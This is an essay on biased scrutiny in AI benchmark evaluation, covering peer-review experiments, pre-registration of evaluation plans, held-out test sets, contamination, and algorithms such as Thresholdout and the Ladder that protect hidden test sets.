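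Edwards and Smith tested this on 54 students whose opinions they had recorded a few weeks earlier. The students read 14 short arguments on seven issues, each consisting of one premise and a conclusion. One argued that the death penalty should be abolished because courts may condemn innocent people. Edwards and Smith told the students to judge how well each conclusion followed from its premise, whether or not they agreed with it. On five of the seven issues, the students rated unwelcome arguments about half as strong as welcome ones and spent significantly longer reading them. When asked afterwards to write down their thoughts, they produced more counterarguments to the unwelcome positions on the same five issues. On the other two issues, the execution of minors for murder and blood alcohol checks, neither ratings nor reading times differed significantly. The longer reading times suggest that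 people reject unwelcome arguments after extra work, which can feel like being rigorous.

While these experiments concern what people already believed, Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) studied hope more directly, in an experiment described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. They told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it changed colour. Some were told that a change meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour. People hoping for a change waited longer before accepting the result than people hoping for none. An evaluator who reruns a benchmark after a low score but stops after a high one behaves similarly.

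### What referees did with identical methods

Scientists might judge methods better than students do, since it is part of their job. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent a manuscript to 75 referees of a journal that championed behaviourist psychology, and 67 returned reviews. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest once the rewards stop, an effect that behaviourists were strongly inclined to deny. Every referee got the same introduction and methods. One group saw results that favoured the behaviourist view. For another group, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves so that the results went against it.

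Referees who saw the welcome results rated the methods 4.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6, while those who saw the unwelcome results rated the same methods 2.4. The two groups rated the topic's relevance almost the same. One referee in the welcome group wrote, "I find little to criticize", while one in the other group complained of "so many problems with this paper".

Mahoney's manuscript also contained an unintended mistake. It described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and a table gave data for 12 children. Three of the 12 referees who saw welcome results (25%) pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw unwelcome ones (71.4%). These groups are small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

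A third group of referees saw no results. They rated the methods at 3.4 and recommended publication about as strongly as the referees who had seen welcome results. Mahoney suggested that journals might ask referees to judge a study's relevance and methods before seeing what it found. He warned that this would not solve every problem, because his referees barely agreed about the quality of the methods, whatever results they had seen.

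*Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), summarises a larger trial by Emerson and colleagues. They sent reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of an invented clinical trial, and 210 replied. The versions differed only in whether the treatment had made a difference. Reviewers recommended publishing the positive version 97.3% of the time and the no-difference version 80.0% of the time. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 of the planted errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other. They also scored the positive version's methods higher (8.24 against 7.53), although the methods sections were identical. The gap in errors found is the closest parallel to benchmarks, because both versions contained the same errors.

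The true effect may be smaller than these trials suggest. Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* reports on a later, preregistered field experiment that found a preference for positive results, but not a huge one. The article adds that the few earlier studies with similar designs generally found larger effects.

Even a moderate difference in scrutiny can mislead a team whose complaints are all true. Suppose a developer's model does well on 12 benchmarks and badly on another 12, and four in each group have a serious fault. If the staff notice faults at the same rates as Mahoney's referees, they will find about three faulty benchmarks in the group with bad scores and about one in the group with good scores. They can then sincerely report that the benchmarks with bad scores are three times as likely to be faulty, even though each group has four faulty benchmarks.

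### When extra suspicion is reasonable

A defender of the developer could reply, with some justification, that surprising results deserve more checking. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that advanced science students, and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy, judged research reports to be better when the reports agreed with their beliefs. Among the students, the effect depended on how strongly they held the belief. This could be prejudice, but someone with good reason for a belief should also suspect a mistake when a study contradicts it.

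Suppose an evaluator knows from other evidence that a model can do a certain kind of work. Suppose also that one test run in five has a serious fault, and that the model scores low on 60% of faulty runs but only 5% of sound ones. Out of 100 runs, the 20 faulty ones give 12 low scores and the 80 sound ones give 4. So 12 of the 16 low scores (75%) come from faulty runs, compared with 8 of the 84 high scores (under 10%). An evaluator with limited time is therefore right to check the low-scoring runs for faults first.

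However, the calculation works only because the evaluator already knew that the model could do the work. If the test was meant to find that out, the evaluator is using the answer to decide which evidence to trust. Wanting the model to succeed doesn't change these probabilities. At a developer, the people who most want a model to succeed are often also the most convinced that it can, so outsiders can seldom tell reasonable suspicion from wishful thinking, and the staff may not be able to either. The high scores also need to be checked eventually, since eight of them are faulty too.

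### From referees to AI evaluators

The people in these experiments were students, members of the public, journal referees and scientists in other fields, not people who run AI benchmarks, so applying the findings to AI evaluators is an inference. It is plausible because an evaluator with a surprising score has a task much like a referee's, with long records to read, little time and many places where a fault might be. The commercial stakes are also higher than they were for Mahoney's referees, who were reviewing an anonymous manuscript.

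There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect. Software does most of the scoring, and an evaluator's opinion of the model cannot change those scores. Rival companies also have good reason to look for faults in each other's favourite tests. But a team still decides which results to investigate, and rivals can't inspect logs that a developer keeps private.

Mahoney's design would be easy to adapt. Researchers could write a report on an invented benchmark, plant several faults in its tasks and harness, and send it to evaluators at two competing developers. Half of the evaluators at each company would see their own model in the lead and half would see it behind, in otherwise identical reports. A third group would get the report without scores. If evaluators found more of the planted faults when their own model was behind, one-sided scrutiny would be the natural explanation. Comparing both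 groups with the one that saw no scores would show whether losing had made people more critical or winning had made them less so. Researchers could also send the report to well-known sceptics, with high scores in half the copies and low scores in the rest.

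## Writing down before the run what each score will mean

Some referees in Mahoney's experiment saw no results, so they had to judge the methods without knowing which verdict would suit them. People who run an AI evaluation can put themselves in much the same position through pre-registration, which means publishing a dated record, before the run, of what they will test and how they will interpret each result. If they call the benchmark irrelevant after a low score, readers can check what they said about it beforehand.

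Fixed test sets and standard metrics leave benchmark evaluators with fewer choices than researchers who design their own experiments, as Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. But evaluators still choose the harness, which can shift a score by several points, and they still decide what the score means. If they don't write that meaning down before the run, they can decide it after seeing the score.

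### Writing the plan

Suppose a developer wants to announce that its new model can repair most routine faults in software it has never seen, and plans to test this on a benchmark of 300 repair tasks. Before the run, the developer writes down the claim in words that a result could contradict. "Strong at software engineering" would fit almost any score, so it writes "working alone, the model repairs more than half of the routine faults in unfamiliar Python programs." The developer also explains why the benchmark is a fair test of this claim and lists the weaknesses it already knows about, for instance that every task comes from an open-source project. This makes it hard to present one of those weaknesses as a discovery after a low score.

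The developer next records the benchmark's name and version, because corrections can change scores, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam. It also names the checkpoint, the exact saved version of the model that it will test. Vaccaro recommends full identifiers, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than "GPT-4". In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the test software checked the identifier returned with each answer against the registered one and stopped the run if they differed.

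The developer then writes the test conditions into the plan: the harness and its version, the exact prompts, and the reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. The plan also limits each attempt to, say, 30 minutes and 200,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). These settings can change the score, as reasoning effort did for o3 on ARC-AGI-1.

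The developer decides to run the whole benchmark five times and to use one main measure, the share of tasks solved, averaged over all five runs. It can also report speed, cost or results by type of fault, but it cannot later make one of them the main measure. If the five runs score 44, 46, 47, 48 and 50%, the registered score is the average, 47%. A developer that had made no such commitment could advertise the 50% instead.

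Finally, the developer needs a rule for excluding faulty tasks. It will exclude a task only if the benchmark's own reference solution fails in the harness, and it will check this before the model attempts any tasks. If the model scored 47% by solving 141 of 300 tasks, and the staff then reviewed its failures and excluded 20 as unfair, the score would rise to 141 out of 280, or 50.4%. The developer could then announce that its model repairs more than half of the faults. Each exclusion might be reasonable, but nobody would have checked the tasks the model solved for similar problems.

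### Setting the thresholds

The thresholds should come from the claim and the margin of error, not from the score the developer expects. With 300 tasks, the 95% margin of error on a score near 50% is about 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or 5.7 percentage points. Repeating the runs averages out chance variation in the model's answers but doesn't remove the error from having only 300 tasks, so the developer keeps the full margin. To support the claim that the model repairs more than half of the faults, the score has to reach 56%, so that the whole margin lies above half.

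The developer sets the lower threshold by asking when the model would be useless for this work. Suppose it judges that below 40%, engineers would spend longer checking the model's repairs than they would save. The whole margin lies below 40% only if the score is 34% or less. The table of readings in the plan then looks like this:

| Average score over five runs | What the developer will take it to mean | What the developer will publish |
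|---|---|---|
| 56% or more | The claim is true of faults like those in the benchmark. The score is no evidence that the model can design new software. | The claim, the score and the margin of error |
| Above 34% but below 56% | The test has not settled the claim. | The score and the margin, without the claim |
| 34% or less | The claim is false under these conditions, and the model is not useful for unaided repair. | The score, and advice not to use the model for unaided repair |
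| Any score, if the harness crashes on more than 5% of attempts | Nothing about the model | The cause of the crashes, and the result of a repeat run under the same plan |

People often leave out a middle category for unclear results, which lets them count an unclear result as a yes or a no. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how language models respond to stated scoring rules, included one. For one of its measures, an estimate of at least 0.30 counted as a clear yes, an upper confidence limit below 0.10 as a clear no, and anything else as in between.

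The developer should also write down the score it expects, say 60%. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which includes a checklist for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to document their expectations and explain how these will limit what they can later say about the results. A recorded forecast also helps readers judge how the developer responds to the score. Extra checks after a surprising score are reasonable, but without a forecast the developer could claim that any score it disliked was surprising.

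Suppose the score is 47%. It falls in the middle row, so the developer publishes it without the claim. Its engineers read the logs and suspect that the 30-minute limit was too short. When they allow two hours, the model scores 58%. They may be right about the limit, and they can publish the second score beside the first, labelled as post-hoc. But they chose the new limit after seeing the model fail these tasks, so to make the claim they should register the two-hour limit and test the model on tasks it has not yet attempted.

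### Lodging the plan and logging changes

Public registries such as OSF and AsPredicted date each plan and let evaluators keep it private until they are ready to release it. Evaluators can also record a hash of the file, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so anyone who has the original hash can detect an edit. The physics study mentioned above hashed the files containing its predictions, pass marks, prompts and scoring scripts, and its software rechecked the hashes whenever someone changed the project. If the researchers found a flaw in a criterion after running experiments, they left the original file unchanged.

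A developer that needs to keep a launch secret can publish only the plan's hash and release the plan later. But the developer could publish hashes of three plans with different thresholds, then reveal only the one that suits the score. Depositing the plans with an outside body would prevent this, because that body could say how many there were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, accepts either a public statement or a plan shared with a credible third party. At minimum, it requires developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion.

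A date shows that the plan existed by then, but the researchers may already have seen some results. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* discloses that most of its record rests on the researchers' own word, and that some of the models' answers already existed, ungraded, when they obtained an outside timestamp. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to confirm that they have not started collecting data. A researcher can lie about this, but a false statement on file is riskier than a vague one in conversation.

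When a plan has to change, the change should be logged with its date, the reason, and whether anyone had seen the scores. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what language models leave out of medical answers, lists each registered test beside the one its authors ran. For one hypothesis, they had planned to exclude empty answers but instead gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a harm score of 4. They report that under the original rule five of the six models would have met the criterion and GPT-5.2 would have missed it, with a p-value of 0.08. The new rule may well be better, since an empty answer leaves everything out, but readers can see that GPT-5.2's result depended on the change.

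### Exploration and weekly releases

Pre-registration needs to cover only the run whose score the developer will present as evidence. Engineers can still run exploratory tests to find out what is wrong with a model, without predicting what they will find. Vaccaro considers pilot testing legitimate and asks researchers to disclose it, including how many prompts and models they tried. Researchers can also register rules for adjusting the design, such as giving the model more context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switching to harder items if it is above 90%.

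Vaccaro ran a simulation to show why the number of attempts matters. It tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher who reported only one combination could have concluded that models show anchoring as people do, that they show none, or that their estimates move away from the number.

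Researchers can write a plan for a model that has not been released yet. This addresses another objection, that models change so often that a careful plan will be out of date before anyone can use it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers finish their procedure on current models, register it with precise rules for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released. Nobody can have adjusted the procedure to suit a model that did not yet exist. A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average.

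Thomas and colleagues' own concern is researchers who use models to label data and adjust the prompt until they get the finding they want. The team tried 11 configurations (prompts and settings) on 20 models, in two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, the models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, and the team counted a false finding if a model chose it at least 53% of the time. In 32 of the 44 cases they could follow up, the configuration that produced a false finding on one model did not produce it on the next. The same was true in 17 of 23 cases in the other task, detecting AI-written peer reviews. They also registered a test of their own method, in which six of the seven configurations that had produced a false finding on the previous model did not do so on the next.

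However, 53% is a low threshold for 100 diaries. Models guessing at random would reach it about 31% of the time, so false findings, which survive in 27% of cases, do no better than chance. This supports the idea that such tricks rarely carry over, but a researcher using so low a threshold would still publish many false findings, with or without registration. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59%.

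An outside evaluator could use the same method for a benchmark by registering the harness and the table of readings for the next general-purpose model from any of several named developers. The method works less well for a developer, which knows its next model long before the public does. The developer could still register its plan, including a rule for choosing the checkpoint, before training ends.

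### Pre-registration in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers already keep a separate test set, which they are supposed to use once, after they finish building a model. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, argue that this still leaves researchers too many choices. They cite an earlier study that predicted how widely social media posts would spread. When the researchers predicted only whether a post would get at least ten reposts, accuracy was close to 100%, because hardly any posts did. When they predicted the number of reposts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. Someone who tried both could publish only the first result.

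Hofman and colleagues therefore designed a form with two parts. In the first, completed before training, researchers state the question, the data, the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare against. In the second, completed after training but before the final test, they describe the finished model and report any earlier access to the test data and any departures from the first part. Researchers can still experiment between completing the two parts.

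Six doctoral students tried the form in 90-minute sessions, using survey answers to predict depression in teenagers. Several had trouble committing to their choices. One wanted to register two ways of framing the problem, and another hesitated between two ways of filling in missing answers. A third decided during training that a different way of filling in missing answers would be better, but kept to the original because of the protocol. Hofman and colleagues think that without the form several students would have tried both framings and chosen between them by their results.

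The students then said what they would do if the final score was lower than expected. Three would have respected the plan, but the other three described going back to the test data, for example by changing the model's settings and testing again. Two of those three had also praised pre-registration. Six volunteers answering a hypothetical question can't show how common this is, and there was no comparison group without the form. But the students had just heard the reasons for pre-registration and had no money at stake, so a form alone seems unlikely to stop a company from doing the same a week before a launch.

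NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021. Authors submitted a research plan, reviewers judged it, and the authors ran the experiments afterwards. Reviewers therefore could not mark down a method because they disliked its results. Mahoney suggested the same reform for journals. The authors were volunteers interested in the idea, so the workshops are better evidence of whether the format is workable than of how it would affect commercial evaluations.

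Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, give an example of a long and complicated registration. They studied systems that identify how the people, places and things in a document are related. In one comparison, they scored the same answers from two systems with the original answer key and then with a published correction of it. The difference between the systems went from 0.031 to −0.005, practically a tie. A plan that does not name the version of the answer key would let an evaluator choose between these results.

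Lu and colleagues froze their plan on 3 October 2026, recorded its hash, and logged 147 later amendments. They also kept predictions that failed. They had expected one result to point the same way in fewer than 80% of 15 repetitions, and it did so in 13 (87%). The registration is weaker than it looks because some of the data, including training runs from September, already existed on 3 October. They acknowledge this, saying they froze the analysis rather than the data. With 147 amendments, readers depend heavily on the labels that separate planned results from exploratory ones. The reversal under the corrected answer key is labeled exploratory.

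### The record in medicine and psychology

Medicine has used registration for much longer. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered its main outcome in advance, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on that outcome. All 25 later trials had registered theirs, and only two (8%) showed a significant benefit.

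Ordinary heart care also improved around 2000, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the decline. They did rule out tougher comparisons in later trials as an explanation, because the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). Their best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found significant benefits on some heart-related measure other than the registered one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials could have reported success.

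In psychology, the largest differences come from registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone has seen the results. Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 44% of registered reports supported their main hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* also cites Allen and Mehler, who found null results in 60% of registered reports, about five times the rate in ordinary papers.

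When researchers register a plan without this arrangement, the effect is less clear. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. On average, 69% of the results in a pre-registered study were positive, against 68% in the others. The pre-registered studies were larger, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and their researchers had more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed (55% against 23%).

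These comparisons can't separate the effect of registering from differences between researchers who register and those who don't. Careful people may be more willing to register, and researchers may also choose the registered-report format for hypotheses they doubt. Scheel and colleagues looked at the first hypothesis in each paper, while van den Akker and colleagues counted results for all the hypotheses they could find, which probably explains much of the difference between 96% and 68% for ordinary studies. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a plan works best when someone reviews it and the results will be published whatever they are. An AI developer can copy part of this by committing to publish low and middling scores, as in the last column of the table of readings.

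Researchers can also register a plan and then ignore it. In *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes specified in advance. In 58 of them, they found discrepancies serious enough to write to the journal, such as missing outcomes or new ones added without explanation. The journals published only 23 of the letters. Registration made the switching detectable, but someone still had to compare the documents. If a developer promises only to "assess coding ability", the plan is too vague for anyone to check whether the developer followed it.

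### What ARC Prize said in advance

In ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 test, a player has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. When ARC Prize launched the test in 2026, it said that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It also expected that AI systems would still need more actions than people to finish a game, even once they could finish it. Later that year, in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score under one of ARC Prize's two harnesses.

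ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. ARC Prize had taken that position at the launch, so OpenAI could not fairly accuse it of changing its standard after Astra passed. But no score could have proved the position wrong, so ARC Prize risked little by taking it.

The expectation about actions was testable, and Astra's results contradicted it. Before the launch, ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions for each level among those who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize reported that its expectation had been wrong and conceded that Astra had overtaken people by this measure.

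ARC Prize's expectation about actions would have been a stronger commitment with a date and a threshold. The September post quotes ARC Prize's launch statement about AGI, but describes the expectation about actions only in retrospect. The figures for Astra also come from the harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, not the standard one that ARC Prize uses for like-for-like comparisons. Someone could have defended the prediction by arguing that only the standard harness counted. ARC Prize did not, but a plan that named the harness would have ruled out that defense. Having seen the results, ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize could register this view as a prediction for its next benchmark.

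## Keeping test questions out of reach

A developer can register a careful plan and still get a meaningless score if its model's training data included the answers. Such contamination is also a convenient reason to reject a high score, because outsiders can seldom prove or disprove it. Benchmark makers can avoid much of this dispute by deciding who can see the questions before they release anything. They have four main choices, which are a public set and three kinds of held-out test set, whose makers try to keep the questions from the people who build the systems.

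| Kind of test set | Who can see the questions | What it costs | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Very little, and anyone can repeat the test or check the answers | Nothing, unless developers filter their own training data |
| Semi-private | The maker, and developers whose servers receive the questions | The maker must run every test and trust the developers | Contamination from copies on the web |
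| Fully private | Only the maker | Developers must hand over a system that runs on the maker's computers | Training on the questions, unless the maker leaks them |
| Written after training | Nobody until the test | The maker needs new questions for each generation of models, and evidence that they are as hard as the old ones | Training on those questions, even by a developer that wants to cheat |

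### The choices in practice

When a benchmark's questions are public, it is up to the developer to keep them out of a model's training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that many developers delete training documents that share too many runs of words with a benchmark. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained small, old language models on the test questions of HELM-lite, a public suite of ten benchmarks, to see how high they would score. One model had 69 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), which is tiny by current standards. After training on nine of the benchmarks, it beat the top score on the public leaderboard for all nine. On MMLU it scored 88.5%, while the leader, Claude 3.5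 Sonnet, scored 80.9%.

The small model scored 0% on the tenth benchmark, which it had not seen, while Claude scored 97.2%. Elsewhere the paper gives the small model's score as 6.8%, but either figure is worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test. Hasan and colleagues deliberately built this worst case and say it is unlikely to reflect normal practice. It proves that a model with no useful ability can top a public leaderboard, but not that any developer has done this. A real case would be harder to spot, because a large model that had memorised some answers would still do fairly well on an unseen test.

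Semi-private sets exist because most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so testing them means sending the questions there. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that sending these to commercial services carries some risk of a leak. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle private information on a screen, allows testing only if the server's operator gives an adequate guarantee that it will not keep the questions beyond temporary logs, train on them or let staff read them. These conditions are sensible, but the benchmark maker cannot easily check that the operator has met them.

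ARC-AGI-2 also has 120 fully private puzzles. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), contestants' software gets four graphics processors, no internet connection and at most 12 hours for a run on the hidden puzzles. These conditions exclude any model that runs only on its developer's servers. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles, at $0.20 a puzzle. That year, ARC Prize verified a 54% score on ARC-AGI-2 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro with a special harness, at $31 a puzzle. The most secure scores therefore come from systems that are weaker and much cheaper than the ones most people want to know about.

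Writing the questions after a model's training has ended avoids the need for trust, because the model cannot have learned from questions that did not yet exist. The problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, for example, were new to any model whose training data ended in 2024. Models trained later could have learned from them, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing when the model's training data ended. An easier method is to write questions as templates and have software fill in new numbers for each test. Zhang and colleagues object that this produces only variations on the same problems, which cover a small part of the subject.

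### How a hidden set wears out

A developer can fit a model to hidden questions without seeing them. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve half of all possible tasks. It tests them on the same 300 hidden tasks and keeps the best. Luck gives each version's score a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, and the highest of 20 scores will be nearly twice that far above the average, so the developer can expect to report about 55%. The versions would probably solve many of the same tasks, which would make the gain smaller. The developer hasn't cheated, but it chose the winning version partly for its luck on these 300 tasks, so that version will probably fall back towards 50% on new ones.

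Someone who wants to cheat can gain more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on contests that report a score for every entry. Suppose a contest has 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. The contestant submits 1,000 files of random guesses, keeps the 500 or so that scored above half, and then submits their majority answer to each question. Each of those files gets only about 50.6% of the questions right, but the vote combines their small advantages and should score about 61%, though it would get 50% on any other questions.

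Four ARC-AGI-1 competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles to give contestants interim scores, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that the organisers disclosed about 10,000 scores. Each score revealed very little, but contestants could see which changes to their software helped. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) proposed using one hidden set for interim scores and another for final ones, which the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark now does. Final scores also leak some information if the organisers reuse the same private set every year, but there are far fewer of them.

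Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, also keeps separate data for its final rankings. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to find signs of the Higgs boson in physics data. Lubos Motl's team led the public ranking but fell to eighth in the final one. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots other contests with wide gaps between public and final scores. Several were included because their gaps were the widest, so they don't show how common the problem is.

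### Two ways to ration the answers

Another remedy is to reveal less each time someone uses the hidden set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout, an algorithm they call Thresholdout. It needs a second set of similar questions, here called the practice set, which the developer can use freely. For each new version of the system, the algorithm does the following:

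1. Score the system on the practice set and on the hidden set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, report the practice score.
3. If they differ by more, report the hidden score with a small random error added, and subtract one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The algorithm also varies the threshold slightly at random, which makes it harder to work out the exact hidden score.

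Suppose the threshold is 4 points and the budget is 10. The first version scores 70% on the practice set and 71% on the hidden set. The developer sees 70% and learns only that the two scores are close. After some tuning, the next version scores 78% on the practice set but still 71% on the hidden set. The gap is now 7 points, so the developer sees something like 71.6%, and the budget falls to 9. The developer learns that the new version improved only on the practice questions, but little else about the hidden ones.

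Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 practice examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no method could predict the label more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst picked variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets, combined the best 500, and measured an accuracy of over 63% on the same hidden set. When the analyst could reach the hidden set only through Thresholdout, this false success disappeared. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables carried information about the label, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good predictor.

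Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and needs no practice set. It controls what a contestant sees on the leaderboard:

1. Score the new entry on the hidden set.
2. If it beats the contestant's best displayed score by more than a fixed step, display the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, display the old score again.

With a step of 5 points, a contestant whose four entries score 60, 63, 58 and 66% will see 60, 60, 60 and 65%. The contestant cannot tell that the second entry was better than the third, and the attack with random guesses depends on such small differences. In a simulation of the attack with 4,000 hidden labels, scores on an ordinary Kaggle leaderboard became badly inflated, while those from a version of the Ladder that sets the step automatically stayed close to the true scores. Blum and Hardt also ran this version on 1,785 real entries to a Kaggle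 contest on photo quality and got almost the same rankings as Kaggle. That contest had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does no harm to an honest contest but doesn't show how much it helps in a corrupted one.

Both algorithms have mathematical guarantees, but these require far more questions than AI benchmarks have. Suppose a benchmark maker wants 95% confidence that all of 100 reported scores are within 5 points of the truth, and gives Thresholdout a budget of 10. Dwork and colleagues' theorem then requires about 55 million hidden questions, though their own experiment worked with looser settings than the proof requires. For similar precision, the Ladder's guarantee requires a few hundred thousand questions. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that lets contestants overfit the Ladder severely when the hidden set is small.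 *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

Cruder measures therefore protect a benchmark with 300 tasks better. For example, its maker can limit each developer to a few runs, round the scores, and keep a second hidden set of tasks for the final result. The maker can still apply the Ladder's main idea by not announcing improvements smaller than the margin of error.

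### Old models, new questions

Researchers can measure how much a test has weakened with use by writing a new version and running the old models on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used for almost a decade to test whether software could name the object in a picture. They gathered new photographs from the same website and period as the originals, had online workers check the labels under the original instructions, and assembled a test set of 10,000. Every model did worse on the new set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. Scores fell by 3 to 15 points on a similar rebuild of CIFAR-10, a set of smaller images.

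Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell probably because the new photographs were a little harder, even though they had tried to match the difficulty of the old ones. If years of tuning on the same test set had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their builders had the most earlier results to learn from. Instead, they lost slightly less. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

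Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* how this could have happened. Recht and colleagues had chosen new photographs to match the old ones on the share of workers who agreed that the label fitted. With only about ten workers per photograph, some unclear pictures got high shares by luck. The new pictures came from an unfiltered pool containing many unclear ones, so more of these were selected by mistake. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photograph, average agreement was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained. Overuse of the original test may account for some of those 3.6 points, but it can't account for much of the original drop.

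*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites similar evidence from Kaggle contests, where a study found that public rankings were a very good guide to rankings on private data, even with thousands of teams competing. One possible reason, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers are in effect already following the Ladder if they use the hidden set only to check whether a new system clearly beats their previous best.

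Language models also have the problem of contamination. To investigate it in GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, Zhang and colleagues commissioned a new set called GSM1k. Human writers, working without AI, saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones requiring the same number of steps. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the answers differed. After further checks, 1,205 of 2,108 problems remained. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old, so the new set was probably no harder.

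Some models still did worse on the new set than on GSM8K, by up to 8 percentage points. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of the problems. Even the affected models could solve arithmetic problems they had never seen. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new set, so its GSM8K score overstated its ability but was not purely the result of memorisation.

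Developers have long since replaced the models in these two retests, and later evidence points to a different weakness. A model can become so familiar with a type of question that keeping the questions secret no longer helps much. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize argues that this happened to its first two puzzle sets. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. As evidence, ARC Prize quotes Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning, which referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC puzzles assign those colours to those numbers, but the prompt contained only the numbers and did not mention ARC. Gemini had evidently learned from ARC material. The public puzzles use the same colour code, so this doesn't mean that the hidden ones leaked. ARC Prize also accepts that developers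 may have trained on such material by accident.

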